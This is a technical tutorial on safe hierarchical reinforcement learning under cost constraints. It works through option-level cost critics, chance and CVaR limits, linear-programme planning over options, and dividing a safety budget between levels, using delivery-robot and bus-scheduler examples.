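**The total must include costs incurred while an option runs.** If the code reads the near-miss sensor only when $\mu$ chooses an option, it does not record the robot's near miss on the 30th step of a 60-step crossing. The crossing's own cost falls from 0.37 to 0, and its option value falls from 0.59 to about 0.22, although the robot's behavior is unchanged.

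**Discounting must depend on the number of elapsed steps.** At $\gamma = 0.99$, a near miss right after a 60-step crossing should count as $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. Code that discounts once per option would count it as 0.99. If the robot made the same crossing as 60 one-step options, that code would give 0.55, so its cost estimate would depend on how the designer divided the trip. Dietterich raises $\gamma$ to the number of elapsed steps to avoid this. The problem does not arise without discounting.

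**The high-level state must include the previous option.** In the lobby, the high-level cost value is 0.46 if the robot has been crossing. If it has been waiting, and the waiting option also stops with probability 0.25, the robot crosses with probability 0.15 and waits with probability 0.85, so the value is 0.16. A critic without the previous option would learn a mixture of the two values that depends on how often each case occurs in the data. The same problem arises in MAXQ, where the next action depends on which subtasks are in progress and on the state of the environment.

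**Both values must refer to the same pair of policies.** Suppose training makes the crossing policy faster and less careful, raising its cost value from 0.5 to 0.8, while the critic still outputs 0.5. Averaging over the current $\pi_H$ then gives 0.46 instead of 0.73. Any method that updates both levels from the same data has this kind of mismatch after each update, though small updates keep it small. Testing can introduce another mismatch if the tester always takes the most likely option instead of sampling from $\pi_H$.

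**A single critic can learn the value of $r - \lambda c$ only if reward and cost share a discount factor.** Suppose $\lambda = 1$, and a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 both arrive 100 steps from now. The combined signal is zero at every step, so its value is zero. But if the designer meant to discount reward at 0.99 and leave cost undiscounted, the correct value is $0.37 - 1 = -0.63$. Separate critics give the right values measured from the start of the episode. Even then, the weight on cost relative to reward has to grow during the episode, reaching about $2.7\lambda$ after 100 steps, so the best choice in a state can also depend on the time.

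Zhang and Whiteson assume that every option can start in every state, but this doesn't restrict the identities. Where some options are unavailable, $\mu$ can give them probability zero, and the identities still hold as long as an option stops when it can no longer run.

### The cost value in the bus scheduler

Qi and colleagues extend the averaging identity to cost in their Proposition 1. For reward they have the weighted average derived above. Their state $S_t$ already contains the previous charger allocation, so they write

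$$V_H^R(S_t) = \sum_{\omega} \pi_H(\omega \mid S_t)\,V_L^R(S_t,\omega), \qquad V_H^C(S_t) = V_L^C(S_t).$$

The cost equation has no average over options. Qi and colleagues justify it by noting that the safety cost depends only on the state and is the same at both levels, so the sums of future costs are equal. This is true of any single run, but a value is an expectation and depends on what is known at the start. They define the low-level cost value from the state alone, although the sentence introducing it mentions both a starting state and a starting option. Under the definition as written, the equation is correct but trivial, because both sides are the same expected total.

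Their algorithm uses a different function. Its cost critic takes both the state and the current allocation, $V_C(S_t,\omega_t)$, and training fits it to the total cost that followed. Such a critic learns a separate value for each option, so the high-level value has to be

$$V_H^C(S_t) = \sum_\omega \pi_H(\omega \mid S_t)\,V_L^C(S_t,\omega).$$

Suppose the scheduler chooses between two allocations with equal probability, and their future costs are 1 and 0. The high-level cost value is then 0.5, which differs from both option-specific values, 1 and 0.

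In training, the correct high-level cost advantages are $+0.5$ for the bad allocation and $-0.5$ for the good one, so a positive multiplier pushes the policy towards the good one. If the code used the critic's output for the chosen allocation as the high-level value, the advantages would be $1-1=0$ and $0-0=0$, and the high-level policy would get no information about which allocation is safer. Raising the multiplier would not help, because the advantages it scales would be zero. Qi and colleagues calculate advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up one-step forecast errors. With an accurate option-specific critic, each error averages zero whichever allocation the scheduler picked, so the advantages also average zero.

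The reported results do not show whether the code makes this mistake. In tests, the trained scheduler violated the safety requirement in 0.8% of episodes at the smaller depot and 1.1% at the larger, compared with 8.9% and 13.0% for a version with a fixed penalty. The cost signal evidently had some effect, but this could be because the averaging is correct or because the charging policy learned to compensate for poor allocations.

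A critic that takes only the state would also work at the depot, and it gets more right than one might expect:

- Its output in the example is 0.5, the correct high-level value.
- Averaged over starting states, its output gives the expected total cost $J_C$, which the designer can compare with $d$.
- It provides a valid baseline for the charging policy. A baseline that does not depend on the charging power leaves the average policy update unchanged, though the updates are noisier than with option-specific values.
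- It gives the right forecast for the next step, because the next state records the allocation now in force.

It cannot compare two allocations in the same state without trying them, so a designer who needs that comparison should keep the allocation as an input and add the average.

### Limits that do not add up

The identity that averages over options holds for any expected quantity, including the expected worst step from now on. The step-by-step recursion also needs a rule for combining the present step with an expectation of what follows. Many safety requirements have no such rule in the original state, so a designer has to change the recursion or enlarge the state.

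#### The chance that a whole run is safe

For a chance constraint, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, write the probability of a safe run as the expected value of a product, with a factor of 1 for each safe state and 0 for each unsafe one. The product depends on the whole history, so the current state may not show whether the run has already failed.

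Adding a yes-or-no flag to the state turns a limit on the probability of failure into an ordinary cost limit. The flag switches on at the first unsafe state and stays on, and the process incurs a cost of 1 only when the flag switches on. The undiscounted total cost is then 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, so its expectation is the probability of failure. A requirement that 99% of runs be safe becomes the limit $d = 0.01$, and all the identities above apply to the enlarged state.

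Schmid and colleagues go further because, under the usual chance constraint, a controller can score better by failing. In their simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using little energy. The standard controller sometimes gave up on the delivery, since failed runs use little energy, and otherwise took a long, safe route. Their version counts energy only for successful runs, and average energy use on those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. This requires the state to also record the energy used so far, so a grid with 10,000 positions and 100 energy levels has a million states.

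For a single option, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* gives a recursion that multiplies instead of adding. If $p(s,a)$ is the probability that one action is safe, the probability that the whole option is safe is

$$p(s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, p(s,a)\,\Big(\beta_\omega(s') + \big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\,p(s',\omega)\Big) \Big].$$

When the option stops, the rest of the product is 1, because later steps don't count. To cover the rest of the episode, a designer can replace that 1 with the average safety of the options $\mu$ would choose next. The averaging identity then holds for these probabilities too. The recursion assumes that, given the states and actions, the safety of one step is independent of the safety of another. The paper proves that if no option lasts more than $N$ steps, the recursion has exactly one solution, and that repeated calculation reaches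 it in at most $N$ rounds. The solution for a single option does not depend on $\mu$, so data gathered under any policy over options can train it.

#### The worst step

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety margin $g(s)$, which is negative when the system has failed. For the robot, it could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. With no randomness and no discounting, the worst margin of the run follows the recursion

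$$V(s) = \min\{\,g(s),\; V(s')\,\}.$$

When transitions are random, the recursion can overestimate the average worst margin because it averages the next margin before taking the minimum. Suppose the margin is now 0.2 m, and at the next and final step it will be −0.1 m or 0.7 m with equal probability. The average next margin is 0.3 m, so a recursion that compares the present margin with this average gives 0.2 m. The true average worst margin is 0.05 m, and half the runs end in failure. Rao and colleagues include an adversary that picks the worst disturbance, which handles any uncertainty the adversary controls, but their recursion still averages over the remaining randomness. To get the exact average, a designer can add the smallest margin so far to the state and count it once, at the end of the run.

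#### Tail risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst $\alpha$ share of runs. Here even averaging over options fails. Suppose the two bus allocations always cost 1 and 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The CVaR of each allocation is its cost, so the average of the two is 0.5. But the worst half of all runs all use the bad allocation, so the true CVaR is 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to the lack of the tower property, by which an average of conditional averages equals the overall average. Expectations have this property, but most risk measures of this kind do not.

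One proposed repair adds the current risk level to the state. In the example, all the runs with the bad allocation belong to the worst half and none of the others do, so the calculation uses a risk level of 1 for the bad allocation and gives the other allocation no weight. This method works for evaluating a fixed policy. Many papers also used it to search for the best policy, but Hau and colleagues prove that the search can fail however finely the designer divides the risk levels. The search can fail because the method lets the policy choose its best action separately for each imagined set of bad outcomes, whereas a real policy has to commit before the outcome is known.

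Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policy evaluation. If a policy's actions depend on the risk level, its calculated value can be better than its true CVaR. This is consistent with the positive result of Hau and colleagues, which covers policies whose actions don't depend on the risk level. Godbout and Durand also construct a problem where no single risk-level-dependent policy is best for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

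Adding the accumulated cost to the state is safer. For a total cost $Z$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_z \Big\{\, z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,Z-z)\big] \Big\}.$$

For any fixed threshold $z$, the expectation is an ordinary expected cost incurred at the end of the episode, so the value identities apply again. For the earlier policy, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and no cost otherwise, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ and $z = 25$ gives $25 + 10 \times 0.1 \times 75 = 100$, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. This approach requires a search over $z$ and adds the accumulated cost to the state as a continuous variable. The controller can also use the accumulated cost to determine how much of its budget remains.

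### A test for the critics

A practitioner with a simulator can check the averaging identity directly.

1. Freeze both policies. Pick about 20 states in which the running option might stop, and record that option with each state.
2. From each state, start every likely option in turn and let both policies run normally to the end of the episode. The average discounted cost estimates $V_L^C(s,\omega)$.
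3. Return to the same state and previous option, draw the option from $\pi_H$ instead, and average the cost again.
4. Compare the average from step 3 with the $\pi_H$-weighted average of the results from step 2, and with the high-level cost value that the training code uses.

If an episode's total cost is either 0 or 1, 400 runs per option give a standard error of at most 0.025. That is small enough for the two-allocation example, where the first two figures should be close to 0.5 and a critic without averaging would give 1 or 0. If the first two figures differ, the simulator is probably not restoring the full state, or the recorded probabilities are not the ones the controller uses. If they match but the code's value is different, the error is in the critic or the averaging.

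Printing each option's high-level cost advantage is also a useful check. If these advantages are all near zero while the simulated costs clearly differ, the code is probably using option-specific values without averaging them. Checking that the weighted advantages sum to zero will not reveal this error. In the example, the weighted sum is zero for both the correct advantages, $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the faulty ones.

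Long options are worth checking separately. If the critic is accurate for one-step options but too low for long ones, it may be leaving out costs incurred during the option. If it is too high for long ones, the code may be discounting only once per option. The same runs can test the reward critic. If the simulator cannot return to a chosen state, the practitioner can still run the test from the start of the episode, where the weights come from $\mu$ alone, but this will not reveal a missing previous option.

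## Choosing among fixed options under a cost limit

If the designer has already built the options, only the policy over options $\mu$ is left to find. If the option models are also known, a planner can find the best $\mu$ exactly by solving a linear programme, without the robot having to learn by trial and error. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums within bounds.

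### The linear programme

The unknowns are frequencies. Let $x(s,\omega)$ be the expected number of times the controller starts option $\omega$ in state $s$, with a start at time $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$ rather than 1. Each start brings an expected reward $R(s,\omega)$ and an expected cost $C(s,\omega)$, both discounted back to the moment the option begins. The totals for an episode are therefore weighted sums of the frequencies:

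$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,\omega} x(s,\omega)\,R(s,\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,\omega} x(s,\omega)\,C(s,\omega) \le d,$$

$$\sum_{\omega} x(s',\omega) = p_0(s') + \sum_{s,\omega} P_\gamma(s' \mid s,\omega)\,x(s,\omega) \quad \text{for every } s' \text{ where an option can start.}$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability that an episode begins in $s'$. The second line, the flow constraint, lets the robot start options in a state only as often as it arrives there. Suppose a delivery round begins with one lobby crossing, whose discounted end-state weight for the lift was 0.41. If the robot has no other way to reach the lift, the frequencies of all the options it starts there must add up to 0.41. Without this constraint, the solver could count reward from a high-reward option in a room the robot never enters.

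The policy follows by division:

$$\mu(\omega \mid s) = \frac{x(s,\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} x(s,\omega')}.$$

If there is no cost limit, a planner can pick the best option in each state without knowing where the robot started. Under a limit, choices in different states affect each other, because cost incurred in one room leaves less for the others. The best policy then depends on where the robot starts, as Feyzabadi (2017) notes in *Robot Planning with Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

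The programme has one unknown for every pair of a state and an option that can start there. In *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013) greatly reduce the number of states in problems without a cost limit by planning only with macro-actions, each a local policy for one region.

### Two routes to one door

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a door by two routes, each of them an option. Arrival pays 10 on the last step and ends the episode. The short route takes 2 steps, each with an expected cost of 0.2, and the long route takes 5 steps at no cost. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.1. The option models are

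$$R_{\text{short}} = 0.9 \times 10 = 9, \qquad C_{\text{short}} = 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.38,$$

$$R_{\text{long}} = 0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561, \qquad C_{\text{long}} = 0.$$

The robot makes only one choice, so the flow constraint is $x_{\text{short}} + x_{\text{long}} = 1$. The short route earns more, so the best policy uses it as often as the limit allows, with probability $0.1/0.38 = 0.263$. The expected return is

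$$0.263 \times 9 + 0.737 \times 6.561 = 7.203.$$

If the robot always had to take the same route, it would have to take the long one, for a return of 6.561, because the short one would break the limit. Choosing between the two at random raises the expected return by about 10%.

Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the robot take the short route slightly more often and add 0.064 to the return. The increase in return per unit increase in the limit, $(9 - 6.561)/0.38 = 6.42$, is the Lagrange multiplier. Once the limit passes 0.38, the robot can always take the short route, and the multiplier drops to zero.

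Two modelling errors from the previous section lead to quite different failures on these numbers:

| Model | Short route: reward, cost | Long route: reward, cost | Chance of short route | True return | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9, 0.38 | 6.561, 0 | 0.263 | 7.203 | 0.10 |
| Discounts once per option | 10, 0.40 | 10, 0 | 0 | 6.561 | 0 |
| Counts cost only at decision points | 9, 0 | 6.561, 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.38 |

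If the planner discounts once per option, the routes look equally good, so it always takes the one with no cost and loses some reward. If it counts cost only at decision points, the short route appears to have no cost, so it takes that route every time and incurs nearly four times the permitted cost. This second error is harder to notice because the return improves and the planner's estimate of the cost is zero.

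### Why a price on cost gives the same answer

The multiplier method replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$. In the two-route example, the priced value of a policy is its return minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which its cost exceeds 0.1. The best priced value is

$$g(\lambda) = \max\{\,9 - 0.28\lambda,\;\; 6.561 + 0.1\lambda\,\}.$$

For any $\lambda \ge 0$, $g(\lambda)$ is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty. It is 9 at $\lambda = 0$, 7.6 at $\lambda = 5$ and 7.361 at $\lambda = 8$. Its minimum is 7.203, at $\lambda = 6.42$. By strong duality, this minimum equals the best return within the limit, which the linear programme also gave as 7.203.

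*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for CMDPs with single-step actions. This is hard to prove because the return is not linear in a policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot can carry on or give up at each of two points, and earns 1 only if it carries on at both. One policy always carries on and returns 1, and another always gives up and returns 0. Averaging their probabilities at each point gives a policy that returns $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, not 0.5. We can instead average how often each policy reaches each point and takes each action there. The second policy never reaches the second point, so these averages describe a robot that carries on half the time at the first point and always at the second, and so returns 0.5 on average.

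Any average of two policies' frequencies therefore belongs to some policy, whose return and cost are the same average of the two policies' returns and costs. So the curve of best return against the cost limit never bends upwards. A straight line can touch this curve from above at the chosen limit, and the line's slope is the multiplier.

The argument also covers fixed options, because their frequencies obey linear constraints of the same form. *Continuous time discounted jump Markov decision processes* supports this more generally by reducing discounted continuous-time problems, even with constraints, first to semi-Markov processes and then to ordinary Markov decision processes. The argument requires the option models to stay fixed, so it does not cover the case where both levels learn.

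Paternain and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit. With finitely many states and options, the linear programme needs only a policy that meets the limit. If the limit in the two-route example were zero, no policy could stay strictly below it, but any Lagrange multiplier above 6.42 would still give the correct answer of 6.561. Continuous states require further conditions, which *Existence of Optimal Policies for Semi-Markov Decision Processes Using Duality* works out for semi-Markov processes.

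Strong duality can fail when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for a transition probability and plans for the worst case. The dual problem then has a different optimal value from the constrained problem. This gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single number. A designer who estimates an option model from a few trial runs and wants to allow for the error could face the same gap.

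Even with strong duality, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ does not determine the policy. At $\lambda = 6.42$, both routes have a value of 6.561 after subtracting $\lambda$ times their cost. A planner that picks the route with the higher value finds a tie, and neither route alone is the optimal mix. The planner still needs the cost constraint to work out how often to take each route.

### How much randomness the limit requires

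If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero unknowns as constraints. This programme has one flow constraint per state and one cost constraint. Every state the robot visits needs at least one option, so in such a solution at most one state has a second option. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that, with $M$ cost constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy.

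The robot can also draw a deterministic policy at random once, at the start of the episode, and follow it to the end. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) shows that for undiscounted total cost with $J$ constraints, a mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies is enough. If the robot passes the same junction 100 times in an episode, it may draw 100 times under the first scheme but only once under the second. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes a third scheme, which allows randomness only up to some step, after which the policy is fixed.

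All three schemes meet the limit only on average. In the two-route example, the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.38 as soon as the robot draws the short route, and it is still 0.2 after the first step. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a stricter rule that the expected cost from then on must stay below a threshold for the current state after every history the robot might encounter. With a threshold of 0.1 in every state, the short route breaks the rule halfway along, so the robot must always take the long route and its return falls to 6.561.

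Under the stricter rule, the best policy may also need memory. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where one action has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost threshold is 0 for the first starting state and 1 for the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, because the process might have started in the first state. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the action whenever the process started in the second state, for an expected reward of $\gamma/2$.

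Gan and Mandal prove that finding a memoryless policy that is even roughly optimal is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. If the policy can use memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time, and that policy exceeds each threshold by no more than a small chosen margin. The controller stores a target for future reward and cost, which it updates after each step, rather than its whole history.

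### Tasks that never end

For a robot that makes deliveries indefinitely, a limit on average cost per step may be more natural than one on a discounted total. *Discrete-time equivalence for constrained semi-Markov decision processes* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) converts such problems, in which actions vary in length, into equivalent problems with equal time steps. *Time-average optimal constrained semi-Markov decision processes* (Beutler and Ross, 1986) shows that, under a single limit on average cost, an optimal policy again needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions.

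*Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (Feinberg, 1994) compares two ways to define the average reward per step when actions have different lengths. The time average is the expected reward over a long period divided by the length of that period. The ratio average is the expected total reward over a large number of actions divided by their expected total duration.

The two averages can give different answers. Suppose the robot repeats the trip to the door forever, without discounting, and its average cost may be at most 0.1 per step. The short route has a cost of 0.2 per step and a reward of 5, and the long route has no cost and a reward of 2.

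- If the robot draws a route once and keeps it forever, it can choose the short route with probability 0.5. Its time-average cost is 0.1, and its time-average reward is 3.5.
- If it draws again before every trip, it can choose the short route with probability 0.714. Short trips take less time, so the robot still spends only half its time on them. The cost and reward per step are again 0.1 and 3.5, and both definitions agree.

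The ratio average would also allow a probability of 0.714 for the robot that draws only once, but its time-average cost would then be 0.143, which is 43% over the limit. Feinberg shows that this violation is avoidable in unichain problems, where every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. These problems have a policy that randomises as it goes and is optimal under both definitions.

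### Early planners for factory robots

Without options, the linear programme for a realistic map can be very large. Feyzabadi and Carpin studied robots, such as autonomous forklifts, that share a factory floor with people. One floor plan of 111 by 270 grid cells produced a programme with 114,862 unknowns, which took three to four minutes to solve, too slow for a robot that has to replan whenever someone moves.

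Feyzabadi and Carpin's first planner, in *Risk-aware path planning using hierarchical constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2014), looks for the shortest expected path while keeping expected total risk under a limit. Risk adds up along the path and is higher in cells near obstacles. The planner groups the cells into rectangular blocks and solves a small CMDP whose states are the blocks. It calculates each block's costs and transition probabilities as if the robot were equally likely to be in any of its cells. Crossing a block is in effect an option, and the planner computes its policy when the robot enters the block, by solving another small CMDP to find a way to the next one.

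(An earlier mission planner, in *Strategic planning under uncertainties via constrained Markov decision processes* (2013), divides the work similarly. It chooses abstract movements under cost limits and leaves the details to a lower-level planner.)

Feyzabadi's dissertation reports tests of the block planner on two factory maps, with five pairs of start and goal on each and 100 runs per pair. These are the results for the larger map, with the flat planner's figure first in each cell:

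| Test | Solver time (seconds) | Mean path length (steps) | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.7 → 6.8 | 484.7 → 444.5 | 2,020 → 5,392 |
| 2 | 180.1 → 7.1 | 356.9 → 319.5 | 2,158 → 2,690 |
| 3 | 223.0 → 3.0 | 156.1 → 142.1 | 525 → 1,165 |
| 4 | 218.0 → 4.3 | 176.2 → 153.0 | 429 → 477 |
| 5 | 228.5 → 6.0 | 265.4 → 240.8 | 1,117 → 1,611 |

Over both maps, the two-level planner was between about 6 and 160 times faster than the flat planner. Feyzabadi considers its solutions comparable in quality in eight of the ten tests. The results were less favourable on the larger map, where all five paths were shorter and riskier than the flat planner's. The flat planner finds the shortest expected path within the risk limit, so a path that is clearly shorter on average has almost certainly broken that limit. On the smaller map, the two-level planner's risk ranged from 15% lower to 37% higher than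 the flat planner's.

Rectangular blocks can also make a plan fail completely, because if a wall runs through a block, the plan may send the robot to a neighbouring block that it cannot reach. Feyzabadi and Carpin's second planner, in *HCMDP* (2015), builds its groups outwards from the goal. A cell joins a neighbouring group if their costs are similar and the group is not full. Otherwise it starts a new group, and the planner later merges groups that are too small. This planner minimises risk and limits path length, the reverse of the first planner.

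To build its high-level model, the second planner simulates trips between neighbouring groups along paths with the fewest steps. The robot makes the actual crossing using a policy from a local CMDP, which may take a different route. The high-level plan can therefore rely on the wrong costs even if the simulations are accurate. The published algorithm also has no step that divides the cost limit among the local problems.

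Feyzabadi proves two guarantees for this planner, both of which hold as the number of simulations grows without bound. First, if the robot can reach the goal from a cell, the grouped model also contains a route from that cell's group to the goal. Second, the planner always reaches a linear programme that it can solve, but it does this by raising the limits whenever the programme has no solution, by 10% at a time in the experiments. As Feyzabadi acknowledges, the final limits may therefore be higher than the original ones. Neither guarantee limits how much worse the plan can be than the best one.

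On a terrain map with 12 pairs of start and goal, the flat planner took between 44 seconds and 22 minutes. The two-level planner took between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds, with at most 200 cells per group and one simulation for every two cells. These times cover only the linear-programme solver, not the grouping or the simulations. Feyzabadi and Carpin describe the loss in performance as moderate. In one test, the two-level plan was less risky than the supposedly optimal flat plan, because the two-level planner had raised the limit on path length, which allowed a detour.

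### What the option set leaves out

The linear programme finds the best policy only for the options it is given, so it can miss better policies that use other options. Suppose the robot could also take the short route slowly, in three steps, with an expected cost of 0.1 on the first step and none afterwards. This option would return $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and exactly meet the limit, while the best mix of the other two routes returns 7.203.

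The multiplier can show whether a new option is worth building. With a multiplier of 6.42, both existing routes have a penalized value (return minus the multiplier times cost) of 6.561. The slow version would have a penalized value of $8.1 - 0.64 = 7.46$, so adding it would raise the best return. A four-step version with a cost of 0.2 on its first step would have a penalized value of only $7.29 - 1.28 = 6.01$, so the best policy would never use it. If an option ends before the goal, the calculation must also include the discounted penalized value of the state where it ends.

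The more serious safety risk is that no policy over the options meets the cost limit. If the short route is the only option, every policy has a cost of 0.38, so the programme has no solution at a limit of 0.1, even if step-by-step control could meet that limit. The second planner raises the limit until the solver succeeds, which hides the problem. It is better to add a fallback option with no cost, such as waiting at the start, so that the planner always has a safe choice. Adding all single-step actions as options would make every flat policy available again, but it would also bring back the large programme that the options were meant to avoid.

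## Dividing the safety limit between the levels

Because the cost limit $d$ covers the whole episode, a designer has to decide how much cost each part may incur. Suppose the delivery robot has a journey of two legs and a limit of 0.3. On each leg it can go slowly at no cost, or go fast for extra reward:

| | Gain from going fast | Expected cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg one | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
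| Leg two | 3 | 0.1 | 30 |

Going fast on both legs would cost 0.5, which is over the limit. The best plan always goes fast on leg two, where each unit of cost gains three times as much as on leg one. That uses 0.1 of the limit and gains 3. The remaining 0.2 lets the robot go fast on leg one half the time, for an average gain of 2, so the journey gains 5 in total.

An equal split gives each leg 0.15. The robot can then go fast on leg one with probability 0.375, gaining 1.5, and always go fast on leg two, gaining 3. The total gain is 4.5, and 0.05 of leg two's share goes unused.

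There are four main ways to impose the limit, and designers often combine them:

| Arrangement | Mechanism | Guarantee | Drawback | Gain on the journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | Both levels deduct $\lambda$ per unit of cost | Average cost meets $d$ if training finds the right price and mix | No protection during training or in single runs | 5 |
| A budget for each option | The high level gives each option a share of $d$ | Total cost meets $d$ if the shares fit within it and every option keeps to its share | Options must work to any budget | 5 at best, 4.5 with an equal split |
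| A standing limit in each option | Every run of an option obeys the same limit | Total cost is at most that limit times the number of options | Unused allowance cannot move | 4.5 with 0.15 per leg |
| A filter on every step | A check replaces unsafe actions | Every action passes the check if a safe alternative exists | The robot loses any reward that requires some cost | 0 if the filter allows no cost |

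### One price for both levels

With a penalty of 10 per unit of cost, going fast on leg two is worth $3 - 10 \times 0.1 = 2$, so the robot does it. Going fast on leg one is worth $4 - 10 \times 0.4 = 0$, so the robot is indifferent. A common penalty is convenient because the robot can decide how to travel each leg without any information about the other.

As with the two routes to the door, setting $\lambda$ to 10 makes the best mix optimal but does not select it, because the two policies in the mix are equally good at that value. When $\lambda$ is just below 10, the robot goes fast on both legs, at a cost of 0.5. When $\lambda$ is just above 10, it goes fast only on leg two, at a cost of 0.1. An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess cost alternates between these two policies. Their average cost is 0.3, but if training stops on the first policy, the robot goes into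 service with an expected cost 67% over the limit.

The bus scheduler of Qi and colleagues uses two multipliers, one for each level. With learning rate $\alpha$, the updates are

$$\lambda_H \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_H + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big), \qquad \lambda_L \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_L + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Both levels have the same expected total cost $J_C$, so each update adds the same amount to both multipliers, and the difference between them changes only if one is clipped at zero. For example, if the multipliers are 2 and 0.5 and the update is −1, they become 1 and 0, and the difference shrinks from 1.5 to 1. If they start equal, they stay equal, so the second is redundant.

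Using different multipliers at the two levels wastes reward. If the multiplier is 12 at the high level and 8 at the low level, the high level rejects a reward gain of 11 per unit of safety cost while the low level accepts a gain of 9. Replacing the low-level gain with the high-level one would earn 2 more reward per unit without increasing the total safety cost. A single shared multiplier is simpler and avoids this loss.

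Qi and colleagues also remark that any suitable CMDP algorithm could solve the two levels independently and in turn, and that this leads to a solution of the whole problem. The two-leg journey is a counterexample. Suppose the high level controls the speed on leg one and the low level controls the speed on leg two. The robot currently goes fast 62.5% of the time on leg one and 50% of the time on leg two. The cost is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3$ and the gain is $2.5 + 1.5 = 4$. Neither level can speed up without breaking the limit, and slowing down would reduce the gain, so the total gain stays at 4 although 5 is possible.

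Slater's condition holds for both levels here, but Qi and colleagues prove their duality result for one level at a time, so it does not rule this out. The symptom is that the two legs' own problems have different multipliers, 10 for leg one and 30 for leg two. At any shared multiplier between those values, leg two would speed up and leg one would slow down. The scheduler updates both levels from the same data, and their multipliers move together, so it should avoid this trap if the multipliers start out equal.

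One level can also make the other's problem unsolvable. If the high level always goes fast on leg one, the cost is already 0.4, and nothing the low level does on leg two can bring it down to the limit of 0.3. The low level's multiplier then rises at every update, which slows the robot on leg two without meeting the limit. The high level needs to slow down on leg one, which it will do if its own multiplier rises too.

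### Budgets and marginal gains

A designer can also improve a division of the limit by moving budget to where it adds more to the total gain. Under the equal split, an extra 0.01 of budget would add 0.1 to the gain on leg one and nothing on leg two, which already has more budget than it can use. Moving 0.05 from leg two to leg one gives budgets of 0.2 and 0.1 and raises the total gain from 4.5 to 5. Moving another 0.01 would lower the total, because the gain would fall by 0.3 on leg two and rise by only 0.1 on leg one.

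Budgets should therefore equalise the marginal gain per unit of cost across options. If an option's gain curve has a corner, the common rate only has to lie between the slopes on either side. At a budget of 0.1, the slope of leg two's gain curve drops from 30 to 0, a range that includes the common rate of 10.

To divide the limit this way, the high level needs an estimate of how much reward each option can earn from the current state at each budget, or at least the slope of reward against budget at the current budget. An ordinary option model doesn't provide this, because it gives a single reward and a single cost for one level of caution. The slope is the Lagrange multiplier of the option's own constrained problem, so an algorithm that trains each option with a multiplier already has an estimate of it. The budget may also affect where the option ends, and so the value of what follows.

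Dividing the limit also requires knowing the least cost at which each option can finish. Suppose a crowd on leg one raises the cost of even slow travel to 0.2. The journey is still possible within a limit of 0.3, but an equal split gives leg one only 0.15, which no policy can meet. It is safer to cover every option's minimum first, then divide the rest according to marginal gain.

If the limit $d$ applies to discounted cost, the budgets of options that start later count less toward it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 0.1 for an option that starts after 60 steps counts as 0.055 toward $d$.

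### Planning again halfway

The best plan for the journey is to go fast on leg two, regardless of what happened on leg one. A robot that solves the problem again between the legs may choose a different plan for leg two, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

The robot can exceed the safety limit if it replans partway through a trip with the full limit instead of what remains. On the return trip, it meets the legs in the opposite order. The best plan goes fast on the lower-cost leg, at a cost of 0.1, and then goes fast half the time on the higher-cost one. If the robot replans after the first leg with a fresh limit of 0.3, it goes fast on the second leg 75% of the time, which brings the cost of the whole trip to 0.4.

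Subtracting the cost so far causes a different problem. On the outward journey, going fast on leg one has an expected cost of 0.4, which leaves a budget of −0.1. A planner that treats this as zero makes the robot go slowly on leg two, although the original plan was to go fast. If the robot goes slowly on leg one, it goes fast on leg two and has budget left over. The average gain is 3.5 instead of 5, and the average cost is 0.25.

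The original plan meets the limit only on average over two cases. Its total cost is 0.5 if the robot goes fast on leg one and 0.1 if it goes slowly, so neither case costs 0.3. Once the robot knows which case it is in, it needs the budget for that case, 0.5 or 0.1.

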